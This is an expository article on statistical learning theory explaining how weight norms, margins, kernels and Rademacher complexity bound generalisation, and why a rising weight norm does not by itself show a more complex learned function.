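# Weight norm as a measure of model complexity, and what a rising norm does and does not show

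## What generalisation theory means by complexity

The weight norm of a machine-learning model is a single number for the overall size of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The usual way to compute it is to square each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new ones, often uses the norm to measure how complex a model is. Older work counted the weights instead. For linear classifiers and their close relatives, theorems support using the size of the weights rather than their number. With neural networks, people often reason more loosely that if the norm rose during training, the network has learned something more complex.

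Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on what "complex" means in the theorems. In them, the word mostly describes a set of models, and only indirectly a particular trained model.

### Why a guarantee has to cover a whole class

To build a spam filter, a learning method receives n labelled messages, the training examples, and returns a predictor, a rule that assigns a label to any message. The predictor's training error is the share of those n messages that it mislabels. Its test error is the share it would mislabel among new messages from the same source, and people estimate it on messages they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A filter that stored the n messages with their labels and tossed a coin for every other message would have a training error of zero and a test error of one half.

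The hypothesis class is the set of candidate predictors, chosen before training starts. For a linear classifier, it contains one rule for each weight vector w, which predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the features of the input x. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, it contains every function the network can compute as its weights vary.

If a predictor is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is a reliable estimate of its error on new data. Each example is like a toss of a biased coin, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, limits the chance that the two errors differ by more than ε to 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and ε at five percentage points, that is about 1.3%. If the data helped to choose the predictor, its training error is a biased estimate, as Bartlett, Montanari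 and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning*. For example, if 1,000 filters guess at random on the same ten messages, on average about one gets all ten right. If a method picks that filter, its training error is zero, but it will still get about half of new messages wrong.

The standard solution is to require the gap to be small for every predictor in the class at once, so that it no longer matters which one is chosen using the data. This is called uniform convergence. *Lecture 16* (Goel, 2023) derives the simplest case, a class with finitely many predictors, by adding up each predictor's chance of failure, which multiplies Hoeffding's bound by the number of predictors. For 1,000 predictors and 1,000 examples, the resulting bound is more than 13, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. About 2,400 examples bring it down to 1.3%. Choosing among more predictors therefore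 requires more examples, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors.

There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so this sum no longer works for them. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) avoids the problem by counting labellings instead of predictors. Many predictors label every point in a given sample identically, so they count as one on that sample. For example, there are infinitely many rules that label a point on a line "yes" if it falls below some threshold, but on r points they produce only r + 1 of the 2^r conceivable labellings.

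The class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 can produce all 2^r labellings of any r distinct points. If points are drawn evenly from the interval, uniform convergence fails, because for every sample the class includes a set of tiny intervals around the sampled points. That set contains the entire sample but almost none of the rest of the interval. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either a class can produce all 2^r labellings for every r, or the number of labellings grows no faster than a fixed power of r. In the second case, an exponentially shrinking term in their bound eventually outweighs this growth, so the gap between sample frequency and true probability closes for all members of the class at once.

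### Counting the weights

Their result leads to the oldest measure of a class's capacity, meaning how many different labellings or functions the class can fit. This measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on d features it is exactly d. Goel's proof starts with d points, each with a 1 in a different feature and 0 in all the others. Setting each weight equal to the label of its point, +1 or −1, produces any labelling. Among any d + 1 points in d dimensions, one is a weighted sum of the others, so the rule's answers on the others constrain its answer on that one, and at least one labelling cannot be produced. Adding a constant term to the rule adds one weight and raises the VC dimension to d + 1, so it still equals the number of adjustable weights.

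In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) extended the count to networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1. They showed that a network with W weights and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W·log₂(eN), which grows only slightly faster than W. About W/ε examples, times a logarithmic factor, are therefore enough for a test error of at most ε, provided the network fits nearly all of them. For networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that with fewer than about W/ε examples, every learning method fails on some distribution of data.

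Leaving out the constants and the logarithm, Baum and Haussler arrived at a rule of thumb of ten training examples per weight for 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested the same figure, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice. With both restored, a network of 1,000 weights and 50 units needs about 3 million examples for that accuracy, compared with 10,000 under the rule of thumb. Baum and Haussler regarded their constant as a clear overestimate.

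In one study of cancer diagnosis, the number of weights was no guide to how well the classifiers would generalise. Ancona, Maglietta and colleagues (2005), in *Regularized Least Squares Cancer Classifiers from DNA microarray data*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish two kinds of acute leukaemia, using the activity levels of 7,129 genes in 38 bone-marrow samples. The ten-to-one rule would have required about 71,000 samples. A linear rule with that many weights can fit essentially any of the 275 billion ways of labelling 38 samples, so zero training error is not by itself evidence of generalisation. The VC bound on the gap is also uninformative, because it is proportional to the square root of 7,130/38, which is about 14, and no error rate exceeds 1. Yet the classifiers made one mistake on 34 new samples, whereas always choosing the more common type would have produced 14. The test was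 small enough that a true error rate of 15% would still be compatible with the result.

This is consistent with the theorems, because a VC bound holds for every distribution of data, including the worst, and the leukaemia samples evidently do not come from the worst. One of the classifiers in the study minimises the squared error on the labels while keeping the sum of the squared weights under a cap. When Ancona and colleagues removed the cap, the classifier still separated the training data perfectly on all three of their cancer data sets, but it made a great many errors on samples left out of training. The number of weights was the same with and without the cap, so it cannot explain the difference.

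Counting parameters can also understate complexity. Bartlett and colleagues discuss the class of rules that classify x by the sign of sin(wx), where w is the only adjustable parameter. This class has infinite VC dimension, even if x is restricted to whole numbers.

### Measuring the size of the weights instead

The alternative to counting is to cap the weight norm, as in the leukaemia classifier. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik) presents the cap as a way of dividing one large class into nested smaller ones. The network stays the same, but the smallest class contains only the weight settings whose norm is at most some B, the next class contains those within a somewhat larger B, and so on. A small B gives a tight guarantee but may fit the data poorly, while a large B gives a looser guarantee but can fit the data better, so B has to be chosen to balance the two.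 In practice, people usually add a penalty, λ‖w‖², to the training loss instead of imposing the cap directly. Here ‖w‖ is the weight norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a convex loss, each cap corresponds to some value of λ. This method is called weight decay because it shrinks all the weights a little at every training step.

Vapnik reports results for a network that read handwritten and printed digits from the US mail. Minimising the training error alone gave an error rate of 5.1% on 2,007 test digits. A method that combined a special form of weight decay with other techniques gave 4.1%, a modest gain of about 20 fewer misread digits.

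A classifier that outputs only a sign gives the same answers when all its weights are halved. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, make the same observation about neural networks, where dividing the weights by a common number can make the norm arbitrarily small without changing the number of errors. A limit on the norm therefore restricts nothing unless something else fixes the scale of the output. The target values of +1 and −1 fix that scale in the leukaemia classifier. The theory of linear classifiers uses the margin instead, which is roughly the distance between the examples and the decision boundary.

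"Size" also has more than one definition. The textbook chapter *Matrix Norms* uses the matrix A with rows (2, −1) and (−4, −2). The entries of A form the vector (2, −1, −4, −2), whose ℓ2 norm is √(4 + 1 + 16 + 4) = 5 and whose ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, is 9. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the ℓ2 norm of its entries, so for A it is also 5.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input vector. *Matrix and vector norms* gives it as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. For this matrix, AᵀA has the rows (20, 6) and (6, 5) and its largest eigenvalue is about 22.1, so the spectral norm is about 4.70. In the direction that A stretches least, the factor is 1.70, and 4.70² + 1.70² gives 25, the square of the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm combines the stretching in all directions, while the spectral norm depends only on the strongest.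 In an example from El Ghaoui's *Hyper-Textbook*, a 4×5 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 5.48 and a spectral norm of 4, so its output is never more than four times as long as its input.

A second matrix D, with a 5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, shows how the measures can part company.

| Norm | What it computes | A: rows (2, −1), (−4, −2) | D: rows (5, 0), (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius (ℓ2 of the entries) | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 5 |
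| ℓ1 of the entries | sum of absolute values | 9 | 5 |
| Spectral | largest stretching factor | 4.70 | 5 |

A is much larger than the other matrix in the ℓ1 norm but slightly smaller in the spectral norm. (Linear-algebra texts often use ‖A‖₁ for a different quantity, the largest column sum, which is 6 for A.) Doubling every entry doubles all of these norms.

Norms appeal to theorists because they can bound complexity with little or no dependence on the number of features. For linear rules with an ℓ2 norm of at most B and inputs of limited length, Bartlett and colleagues use a complexity penalty of B/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This penalty does not depend on the number of features, d. If the ℓ1 norm is capped instead, the penalty is B·√(log d / n), and with 7,129 genes as features, the √(log d) factor is only about 3. Peter Bartlett proved a bound of this kind for neural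 networks in 1996.

### The class and the predictor

All of these quantities describe classes. VC dimension is defined for a class, and the penalty B/√n covers every linear rule with norm at most B. A trained model is a single member of its class and may be much simpler than the class allows. The complexity of the learned predictor itself is called its effective complexity, and researchers have measured it by effective degrees of freedom, rank and description length, among other things. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) defines capacity as the upper limit of the effective complexity of all the members of a class. In its example, the class of functions ax² + bx + c has quadratic capacity, but the member with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is the straight line x + 1, whose effective complexity is linear.

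The weight norm fits awkwardly into this scheme because it can be computed for a single model. Neyshabur and colleagues explain how to get a guarantee from a number computed for one predictor. Suppose a trained model has norm 10. One considers the class of all models of the same design with norm 10 or less, works out the capacity of that class, and applies the resulting bound to the trained model. The model's norm is used only to select the class. The capacity and the bound then describe the whole class, including its worst member, and a class with a larger norm limit still contains all the simple predictors of the smaller one. The lines x and 100x are both straight, although their coefficient norms are 1 and 100.

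When a model's weight norm rises during training, the smallest norm-limited class that contains the model grows, and any guarantee based on the norm alone becomes weaker. The rise is often also taken as a sign that the model now computes something more complicated. That is a claim about effective complexity, and a theory of capacity does not by itself support it.

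## How norm and margin are related in linear and kernel classifiers

A linear classifier uses only the sign of its raw output, w·x, so its weight norm means little unless the scale of that output is fixed. In the theory, the margin fixes this scale, and it has two definitions.

### Functional and geometric margin

Suppose a training example x has the label y, which is +1 or −1. Its functional margin is y(w·x), the label times the raw output. A positive value means that the classifier labels the example correctly. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, treat a large positive value as a sign of confidence, but they also point out a flaw in the measure. Replacing w with 2w doubles every functional margin without changing a single label. (Many linear classifiers add a constant b to w·x. One can treat b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so the formulas here omit it.)

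The geometric margin is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, which is the set of points where w·x = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, so the shortest path from a correctly labelled positive example to the boundary runs straight back along w. Travelling a distance γ along that path leads to the point x − γw/‖w‖, where w/‖w‖ is the vector of length one that points the same way as w. If this point lies on the boundary, then

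w·(x − γw/‖w‖) = 0.

Since w·w = ‖w‖², this simplifies to w·x = γ‖w‖. Including the label, so that the formula also covers negative examples, gives

γ = y(w·x)/‖w‖.

The geometric margin of an example is its distance from the decision boundary, which equals the functional margin divided by the weight norm. Doubling w doubles both the functional margin and the norm, so the distance stays the same. A classifier's geometric margin on a training set is the smallest such distance among the training examples.

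### The support vector machine

When a linear rule can separate the training data, usually infinitely many can. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the largest geometric margin. Each boundary corresponds to infinitely many weight vectors that differ only in length, so the method must also fix the length. One option is to require ‖w‖ = 1 and maximise the smallest functional margin, which then equals the geometric margin. Ng and Ma explain that this constraint is hard for optimisation software to handle because the vectors of length one do not form a convex set.

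Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, fix the product of the margin and the norm at 1 instead. This amounts to setting the smallest functional margin to 1. The geometric margin is then

γ = 1/‖w‖,

and the largest margin belongs to the smallest norm. The training problem becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The constraints require functional margins of at least 1, and at the solution the smallest is exactly 1. If all were larger, one could shorten w slightly and still satisfy every constraint, so w would not have the smallest norm. This version is called the hard-margin SVM because it allows no exceptions.

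Suppose there is a positive example at (2, 0) and a negative one at (−2, 0). Both constraints reduce to 2w₁ ≥ 1, and a nonzero w₂ would only add to the norm, so the solution is w = (0.5, 0). Its norm is 0.5 and its margin is 2. If the examples are at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) instead, the constraint is 0.1w₁ ≥ 1 and the solution is w = (10, 0), with norm 10 and margin 0.1. Doubling the weights gives norms of 1 and 20, but the margins are still 2 and 0.1.

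The vector (10, 0) also separates the first pair of examples, with a margin of 2. So a vector of norm 10 can have a margin of 2 or 0.1, depending on the examples. Computing the margin from the norm also requires knowing that the smallest functional margin is 1.

Even with that convention, the norm depends on the units of the input. The second pair is the first pair shrunk by a factor of 20, as a change of units would do. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) divides the margin γ by R, the length of the longest input, before using it in a generalisation bound. For both pairs γ/R is 1, so on this measure the two problems are equally easy. A harder problem has positive examples at (0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2) and negative ones at (−0.1, 2) and (−0.1, −2). The solution is again w = (10, 0) with margin 0.1, but R is now about 2, so γ/R is only about 0.05.

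The type of norm also determines how the margin measures distance. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, give the general rule: minimising the ℓp norm of w maximises the margin in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the ordinary ℓ2 norm, both are ℓ2. If one minimises the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, the distance between two points becomes the largest difference in any single coordinate. For w = (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ1 norm is 7. An example with a functional margin of 1 is then 1/5 from the boundary in ordinary distance and 1/7 in the other. (Hofmann and colleagues use "margin" for the full width of the gap between the two classes, which is 2/‖w‖.)

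The link between a small norm and a large margin also assumes that the data are separable. Boser and colleagues note that if no linear rule separates the data, the largest margin may be negative, in which case its size is the distance by which the worst example lies on the wrong side. They then fix the product of margin and norm at −1, so maximising the margin means maximising the norm.

### Allowing some errors

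A hard-margin SVM has no solution when the data are not separable. Even when they are, a single outlier can make the boundary swing sharply and leave a much smaller margin, as Ng and Ma illustrate. Boser and colleagues encountered this problem with images of digits from real mail. The training images were separable, but some were meaningless or ambiguous, and removing them lowered the test error.

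Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced the soft-margin SVM, which lets examples fall short at a cost. In its usual form, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of a functional margin of 1. It is zero for an example that meets the target, between 0 and 1 for one that is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and above 1 for a misclassified example. The first term of the objective penalises a large norm, and hence a narrow band around the boundary, while the second penalises shortfalls on the training examples. The constant C sets how much the norm can increase to reduce the total shortfall by a given amount. Cortes and Vapnik would have preferred to minimise the number of training errors, but that problem is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method for it is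 known. The sum of the shortfalls is easy to minimise and is never less than the number of errors.

Combining the two pairs from the earlier example into one data set shows how C affects the norm. The positive examples are at (2, 0) and (0.1, 0), and the negative ones are at (−2, 0) and (−0.1, 0). With C = 1, the solution is w = (0.5, 0). The outer points meet the target exactly, and the inner points each have a functional margin of 0.05, a shortfall of 0.95. Between C = 2.5 and C = 50, lengthening w by a small step increases the first term of the objective by ‖w‖ times the step and reduces the second by 0.2C times the step. These changes balance at the solution, so the norm is 0.2C. At C = 50, the norm reaches 10, the shortfalls vanish and the solution is the hard-margin one.

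As the norm rises from 0.5 to 10, the boundary stays at x₁ = 0, so every example stays at the same distance from it, with the nearest 0.1 away. No prediction changes either, but 1/‖w‖ falls from 2 to 0.1. In a soft-margin SVM, 1/‖w‖ is half the width of a band around the boundary that examples may enter with a penalty. It equals the distance to the nearest example only if no example lies inside the band.

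### Kernels

A linear rule can have a curved boundary in the input space if it is applied to features computed from the input. Suppose the numbers −2 and 2 have positive labels and 0 has a negative one. No single threshold separates the two classes, but the rule sign(x² − 2) does, and it is linear in the features x² and 1. In general, a feature map φ turns each input x into a vector φ(x), and the classifier computes sign(w·φ(x)). All the results above still hold, but the margin is now a distance in feature space rather than input space.

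Feature vectors can be very long. Ng and Ma consider all products of up to three of 1,000 input numbers, which come to about a billion features. An SVM does not need to compute them one by one. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, as with the points (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where w is one eighth of the first point minus one eighth of the second. The output on a new input therefore depends only on dot products between it and the training examples. For the billion features, the dot product φ(x)·φ(z) equals

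1 + x·z + (x·z)² + (x·z)³,

which takes about a thousand multiplications. A function k(x, z) that equals φ(x)·φ(z) for some feature map is a kernel. The Gaussian kernel,

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²),

corresponds to infinitely many features. It is 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, show that the weighted-sum form is not special to the SVM. They consider any training objective that adds a loss, which depends on the classifier's outputs on the training examples, to a penalty that strictly increases with the norm. Every minimiser of such an objective has the form

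w = α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₙφ(xₙ).

They prove this by splitting w into a weighted sum of the φ(xᵢ) and a remainder v that is perpendicular to every φ(xᵢ). The remainder contributes v·φ(xᵢ) = 0 to the output on each training example, so it has no effect on the loss, but by Pythagoras's theorem it adds ‖v‖² to the squared norm. Removing a nonzero v therefore lowers the penalty without changing the loss, so v must be zero in any minimiser. Kimeldorf and Wahba had proved the version for squared error in 1971.

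Even with infinitely many features, training then only has to find n numbers, the coefficients α. The norm can be computed from them as well. Multiplying out w·w gives

‖w‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = αᵀKα,

where K is the n × n table of kernel values between training examples. Its square root, ‖w‖, is the RKHS norm, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a kernel defines. For a linear kernel, k(x, z) = x·z, it is the ordinary weight norm.

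### Why a small RKHS norm means a smooth function

Write f(x) for the raw output w·φ(x). The difference between the outputs at two inputs is w·(φ(x) − φ(z)), and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared length of φ(x) − φ(z) is 2 − 2k(x, z), which is at most ‖x − z‖²/σ². It follows that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖x − z‖/σ.

A small norm therefore limits how steep the function can be. With σ = 1, a function that rises from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2 must have a norm of at least 10.

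The norm restricts a function's frequencies as well as its slope. The Fourier transform describes a function as a combination of waves of different frequencies, with rapid changes requiring high frequencies. When a kernel depends only on the difference x − z, the squared norm of a function f is, up to a constant, the energy of f at each frequency divided by the kernel's Fourier transform there, added up over all frequencies. *Approximation beats concentration?* (2018) uses this formula to compare kernels. As Hofmann and colleagues explain, frequencies that are weak in the kernel contribute heavily to the norm. The Gaussian's transform shrinks in proportion to exp(−σ²ω²/2) as the frequency ω grows, so the contribution of a wave with fixed energy to the squared norm grows as exp(σ²ω²/2). With σ = 1, a wave of frequency 3 contributes 90 times as much as a very slow one with the same energy,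 and a wave of frequency 5 contributes about 268,000 times as much.

*Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) gives a version without Fourier transforms, obtained by expanding this exponential. For a function f of one variable, and again up to a constant, the squared norm is the integral of f², plus σ²/2 times the integral of its squared slope, plus a positive multiple of the integral of each higher derivative squared. A function with a jump or a sharp corner has an infinite norm under a Gaussian kernel.

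### How the kernel decides what counts as simple

The same wave adds more to the squared norm when the bandwidth is larger. At frequency 3, it adds about 3 times as much as a very slow wave for σ = 0.5, 90 times as much for σ = 1 and 66 million times as much for σ = 2. *Approximation beats concentration?* shows that halving the bandwidth increases the norm of a given function of one variable by a factor of at most √2, but that doubling it can increase the norm without limit, because some functions have a finite norm under the narrower kernel and an infinite one under the wider.

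The norm also depends on the shape of the kernel. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is rounded. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) uses the two as its examples of a non-smooth and a smooth kernel. The Laplacian belongs to the Matérn family. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), the high-frequency energy of a function with a finite norm under a Matérn kernel may decay at only a polynomial rate, whereas a Gaussian kernel requires exponential decay. Functions with corners can therefore have a modest norm under a Laplacian kernel.

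For two examples with opposite labels and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the hard-margin SVM has a norm of √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two examples.

| Kernel | Norm for (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | Norm for (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 5.10 | 100.00 |
| Laplacian, σ = 1 | 1.43 | 3.32 |

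All ten classifiers have the boundary x₁ = 0 and label the points on each side the same way, but their norms range from 0.5 to 100. Comparing norms across kernels is therefore as uninformative as comparing them across output scales. For example, multiplying a kernel by 4 halves the norm of every function. Comparisons within a row are informative, because separating the closer pair requires a function that changes faster, which has a larger norm.

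*Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization* (2013) describes each kernel's norm as a different notion of smoothness. A small norm means a gentle slope under a linear kernel, and under a polynomial kernel it rules out large coefficients. None of these notions necessarily suits the task. Hofmann and colleagues observe that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a Gaussian kernel. A rule that depends on neighbouring pixels is therefore exactly as simple, by this norm, as the corresponding rule for scattered pixels.

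In the row for σ = 0.1, the norm is almost the same for the two pairs. When the bandwidth is much smaller than the distances between training examples, every kernel value between different examples is close to 0, and K is close to the identity matrix. Fitting n labels of +1 and −1 exactly then takes a norm of about √n, whatever the labels are. With 100 examples, the norm is about 10, both for labels that follow a simple rule and for labels chosen by tossing a coin.

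## Generalisation bounds based on norm and margin

The standard way to derive a generalisation bound from the norm starts by measuring how well classifiers with a limited weight norm can fit labels assigned by coin toss.

### Fitting random signs

Take n training inputs and toss a fair coin for each, which gives every input a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then search the class for the function f whose outputs agree best with these signs. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the score of this best function, averaged over all the possible tosses:

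Rademacher complexity = average over σ of the maximum over f of (1/n)·Σ σᵢf(xᵢ).

A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, because on average its outputs agree with random signs no more than they disagree. If a class of rules with outputs of +1 and −1 can produce every labelling of the sample, it always contains a perfect match for the random signs, so its complexity is 1. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) use this definition in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) double the score and take its absolute value, which changes some constants in their results.

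A second sample of n examples from the same source connects the random signs to the generalisation gap. A predictor's error on this sample equals its test error on average, so the largest gap between test and training error in the class is on average no larger than the largest difference between the errors on the two samples. Swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because both come from the same source, but it reverses the sign of the i-th term in the difference. Deciding each swap by a coin toss puts a random sign in front of every term. The two samples then contribute one Rademacher complexity each, so the largest gap is on average at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class's errors.

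That result concerns the largest gap averaged over training samples. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality implies that the gap exceeds its average by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this excess is 1.2 percentage points.

The complexity also bounds the gap from below. Awasthi and colleagues cite a result for classes whose functions take values between −1 and 1 and come in pairs f and −f: the largest absolute gap is on average at least half of the complexity minus 1/√n. If the complexity is high, some function in the class therefore behaves quite differently on new data than on the training data.

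### The complexity of linear predictors

Consider all linear predictors w·x with a weight norm of at most B, and write s for the signed sum of the inputs, Σσᵢxᵢ. The score of a weight vector w is then w·s/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·s is at most ‖w‖·‖s‖, with equality when w points in the same direction as s. The best score is therefore B‖s‖/n, and only the average length of s remains to be found. Multiplying out its square gives

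‖s‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

The coin tosses are independent, so for two different examples σᵢσⱼ is +1 as often as −1, and the second sum averages to zero. The first sum is at most nR², where R is the largest length of an input. An average length is never more than the square root of the average squared length (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the average length of s is at most R√n. Dividing by n and multiplying by B gives

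Rademacher complexity ≤ BR/√n.

Two examples show how accurate this estimate is. With B = 1 and inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), s always has length √2, so the complexity is √2/2, or 0.71, which equals the estimate. If both inputs are (1, 0), s has length 2 half the time, when the signs agree, and length 0 otherwise. The complexity is then 0.5, smaller than the estimate by a factor of √2. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the complexity is never smaller than the estimate by more than this factor, provided the estimate uses the actual lengths of the inputs, (B/n)·√(Σ‖xᵢ‖²), instead of the largest one.

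The number of features does not appear in the result. Bartlett and Mendelson carry out the same calculation for kernel classifiers, with k(xᵢ, xᵢ) in place of ‖xᵢ‖² and B as the bound on the RKHS norm. For a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so the complexity is at most B/√n, even though the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

### From outputs to errors

This calculation covers the classifier's raw outputs, but its errors depend only on the signs of those outputs. An arbitrarily small change in an output near zero can turn a correct answer into an error, so limiting the complexity of the outputs does not by itself limit the complexity of the errors. The solution is to replace this sudden jump with a ramp loss, which is 1 when an example's functional margin is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a correctly classified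 example with a functional margin of 0.03 has a loss of 0.7.

The average cost on new data is at least the test error, because every error costs 1. On the training set, it is at most the share of examples with a margin below ρ. The ramp's slope is never steeper than 1/ρ, and by a lemma of Ledoux and Talagrand, passing the outputs through such a function multiplies their Rademacher complexity by at most 1/ρ. Putting these steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ every w with norm at most B satisfies

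test error ≤ (share of training examples with functional margin below ρ) + 2BR/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

Dividing a weight vector by its own length changes none of its predictions and turns functional margins into geometric ones. With B = 1 and ρ = γ, the bound becomes

test error ≤ (share of training examples with geometric margin below γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

One can also leave the weights as they are and set ρ to 1, the target that the support vector machine uses. The middle term is then 2BR/√n, which is proportional to the cap on the norm. (In the original version by Bartlett and Mendelson, the middle term is twice as large.)

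If R = 1, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the middle term is 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2. If every training example has a margin of at least 0.1, the test error is at most about 21%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on the number of features, whereas a VC penalty of √(d/n) would be about 316 for a billion features. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) describes learning with margins as one of the main settings in which generalisation does not depend on the number of parameters.

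For γ = 0.01, the middle term is 2, so the bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing the term back down to 0.2 takes a million examples.

The bound can still be useful when a few examples lie near the boundary. Suppose 3% of the 10,000 examples have margins between 0.01 and 0.1 and the rest have larger margins. With γ = 0.01 the bound is useless, but with γ = 0.1 it is 3% + 20% + 1.2%, or about 24%. A larger γ shrinks the middle term and usually raises the first, so the best choice depends on the whole distribution of margins, not just the smallest.

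For small data sets, the bound is too weak to explain much. The leukaemia classifiers trained on 38 samples made only one mistake on 34 new ones. A geometric margin cannot exceed R, so with 38 samples the middle term is at least 2/√38, or 0.32, and the confidence term adds another 0.20. Even with the largest possible margin, the bound on the error rate would be at least 52%.

A Gaussian kernel classifier with a very small bandwidth fits random labels as easily as real ones, so its fit to the training data should not earn it a guarantee, and the bound does not give one. Whatever the labels are, the classifier reaches functional margins of 1 with a norm of about √n. With ρ = 1 and R = 1, the middle term is then about 2 for any number of examples.

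### What the bound assumes

The cap B and the margin ρ must be fixed before seeing the data, but the norm and margins of a trained classifier are known only after training. The usual remedy is to list margins in advance, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, and apply the theorem to each. The first margin gets half of the permitted failure probability δ, the second a quarter, and so on. After training, one uses the largest margin on the list that does not exceed the observed one. If the observed margin is 0.1, this is 1/16, the fifth on the list. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the middle term then rises from 0.20 to 0.32 and the confidence term from 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. A finer list would raise the bound less. The same method works for norm caps. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, proved an early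 bound that holds for all margins at once.

The features or kernel must also be fixed in advance. If someone tries twenty kernel bandwidths and keeps the best, the guarantee has to cover all twenty.

All inputs, including those outside the training set, must have length at most R. This is automatic for a Gaussian kernel, where every feature vector has length 1. With raw measurements, one rare and very long input can make R large. For the Rademacher term alone, a limit on the average squared length is enough.

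The training examples must also be independent draws from one source, and the new examples must come from that same source. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that results of this kind are not valid otherwise, and gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to tweets. To see why independence matters, suppose someone tosses a fair coin once, scores it as 0 or 1, and writes down the result 10,000 times. The average of the list is always half a unit away from the true mean of 0.5. A training set full of near-copies has a milder form of the same problem, because the n in the formula overstates the amount of evidence.

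None of these conditions restricts the labels, so the bound still holds when some labels are wrong. It may well be uninformative then, because fitting wrong labels tends to require a large norm.

### Fat-shattering dimension

The VC dimension ignores how close the points are to the decision boundary. The fat-shattering dimension is a counterpart that takes this margin into account. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, trace it to Kearns and Schapire (1994).

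A class of functions γ-shatters a set of points if we can choose a reference level for each point such that, however the points are labelled, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at every positive point and at least γ below it at every negative point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

For linear functions with a weight norm of at most 1, the calculation with random signs also gives this dimension. Suppose the class γ-shatters m points, with all the reference levels at zero. For every choice of signs there is then a w with σᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ at all m points. Adding up these inequalities gives w·s ≥ mγ, where s is again the signed sum of the points, so s must have a length of at least mγ for every choice of signs. But the average of ‖s‖² is at most mR², so for some choice the length is at most R√m. Hence mγ ≤ R√m,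 and

m ≤ (R/γ)².

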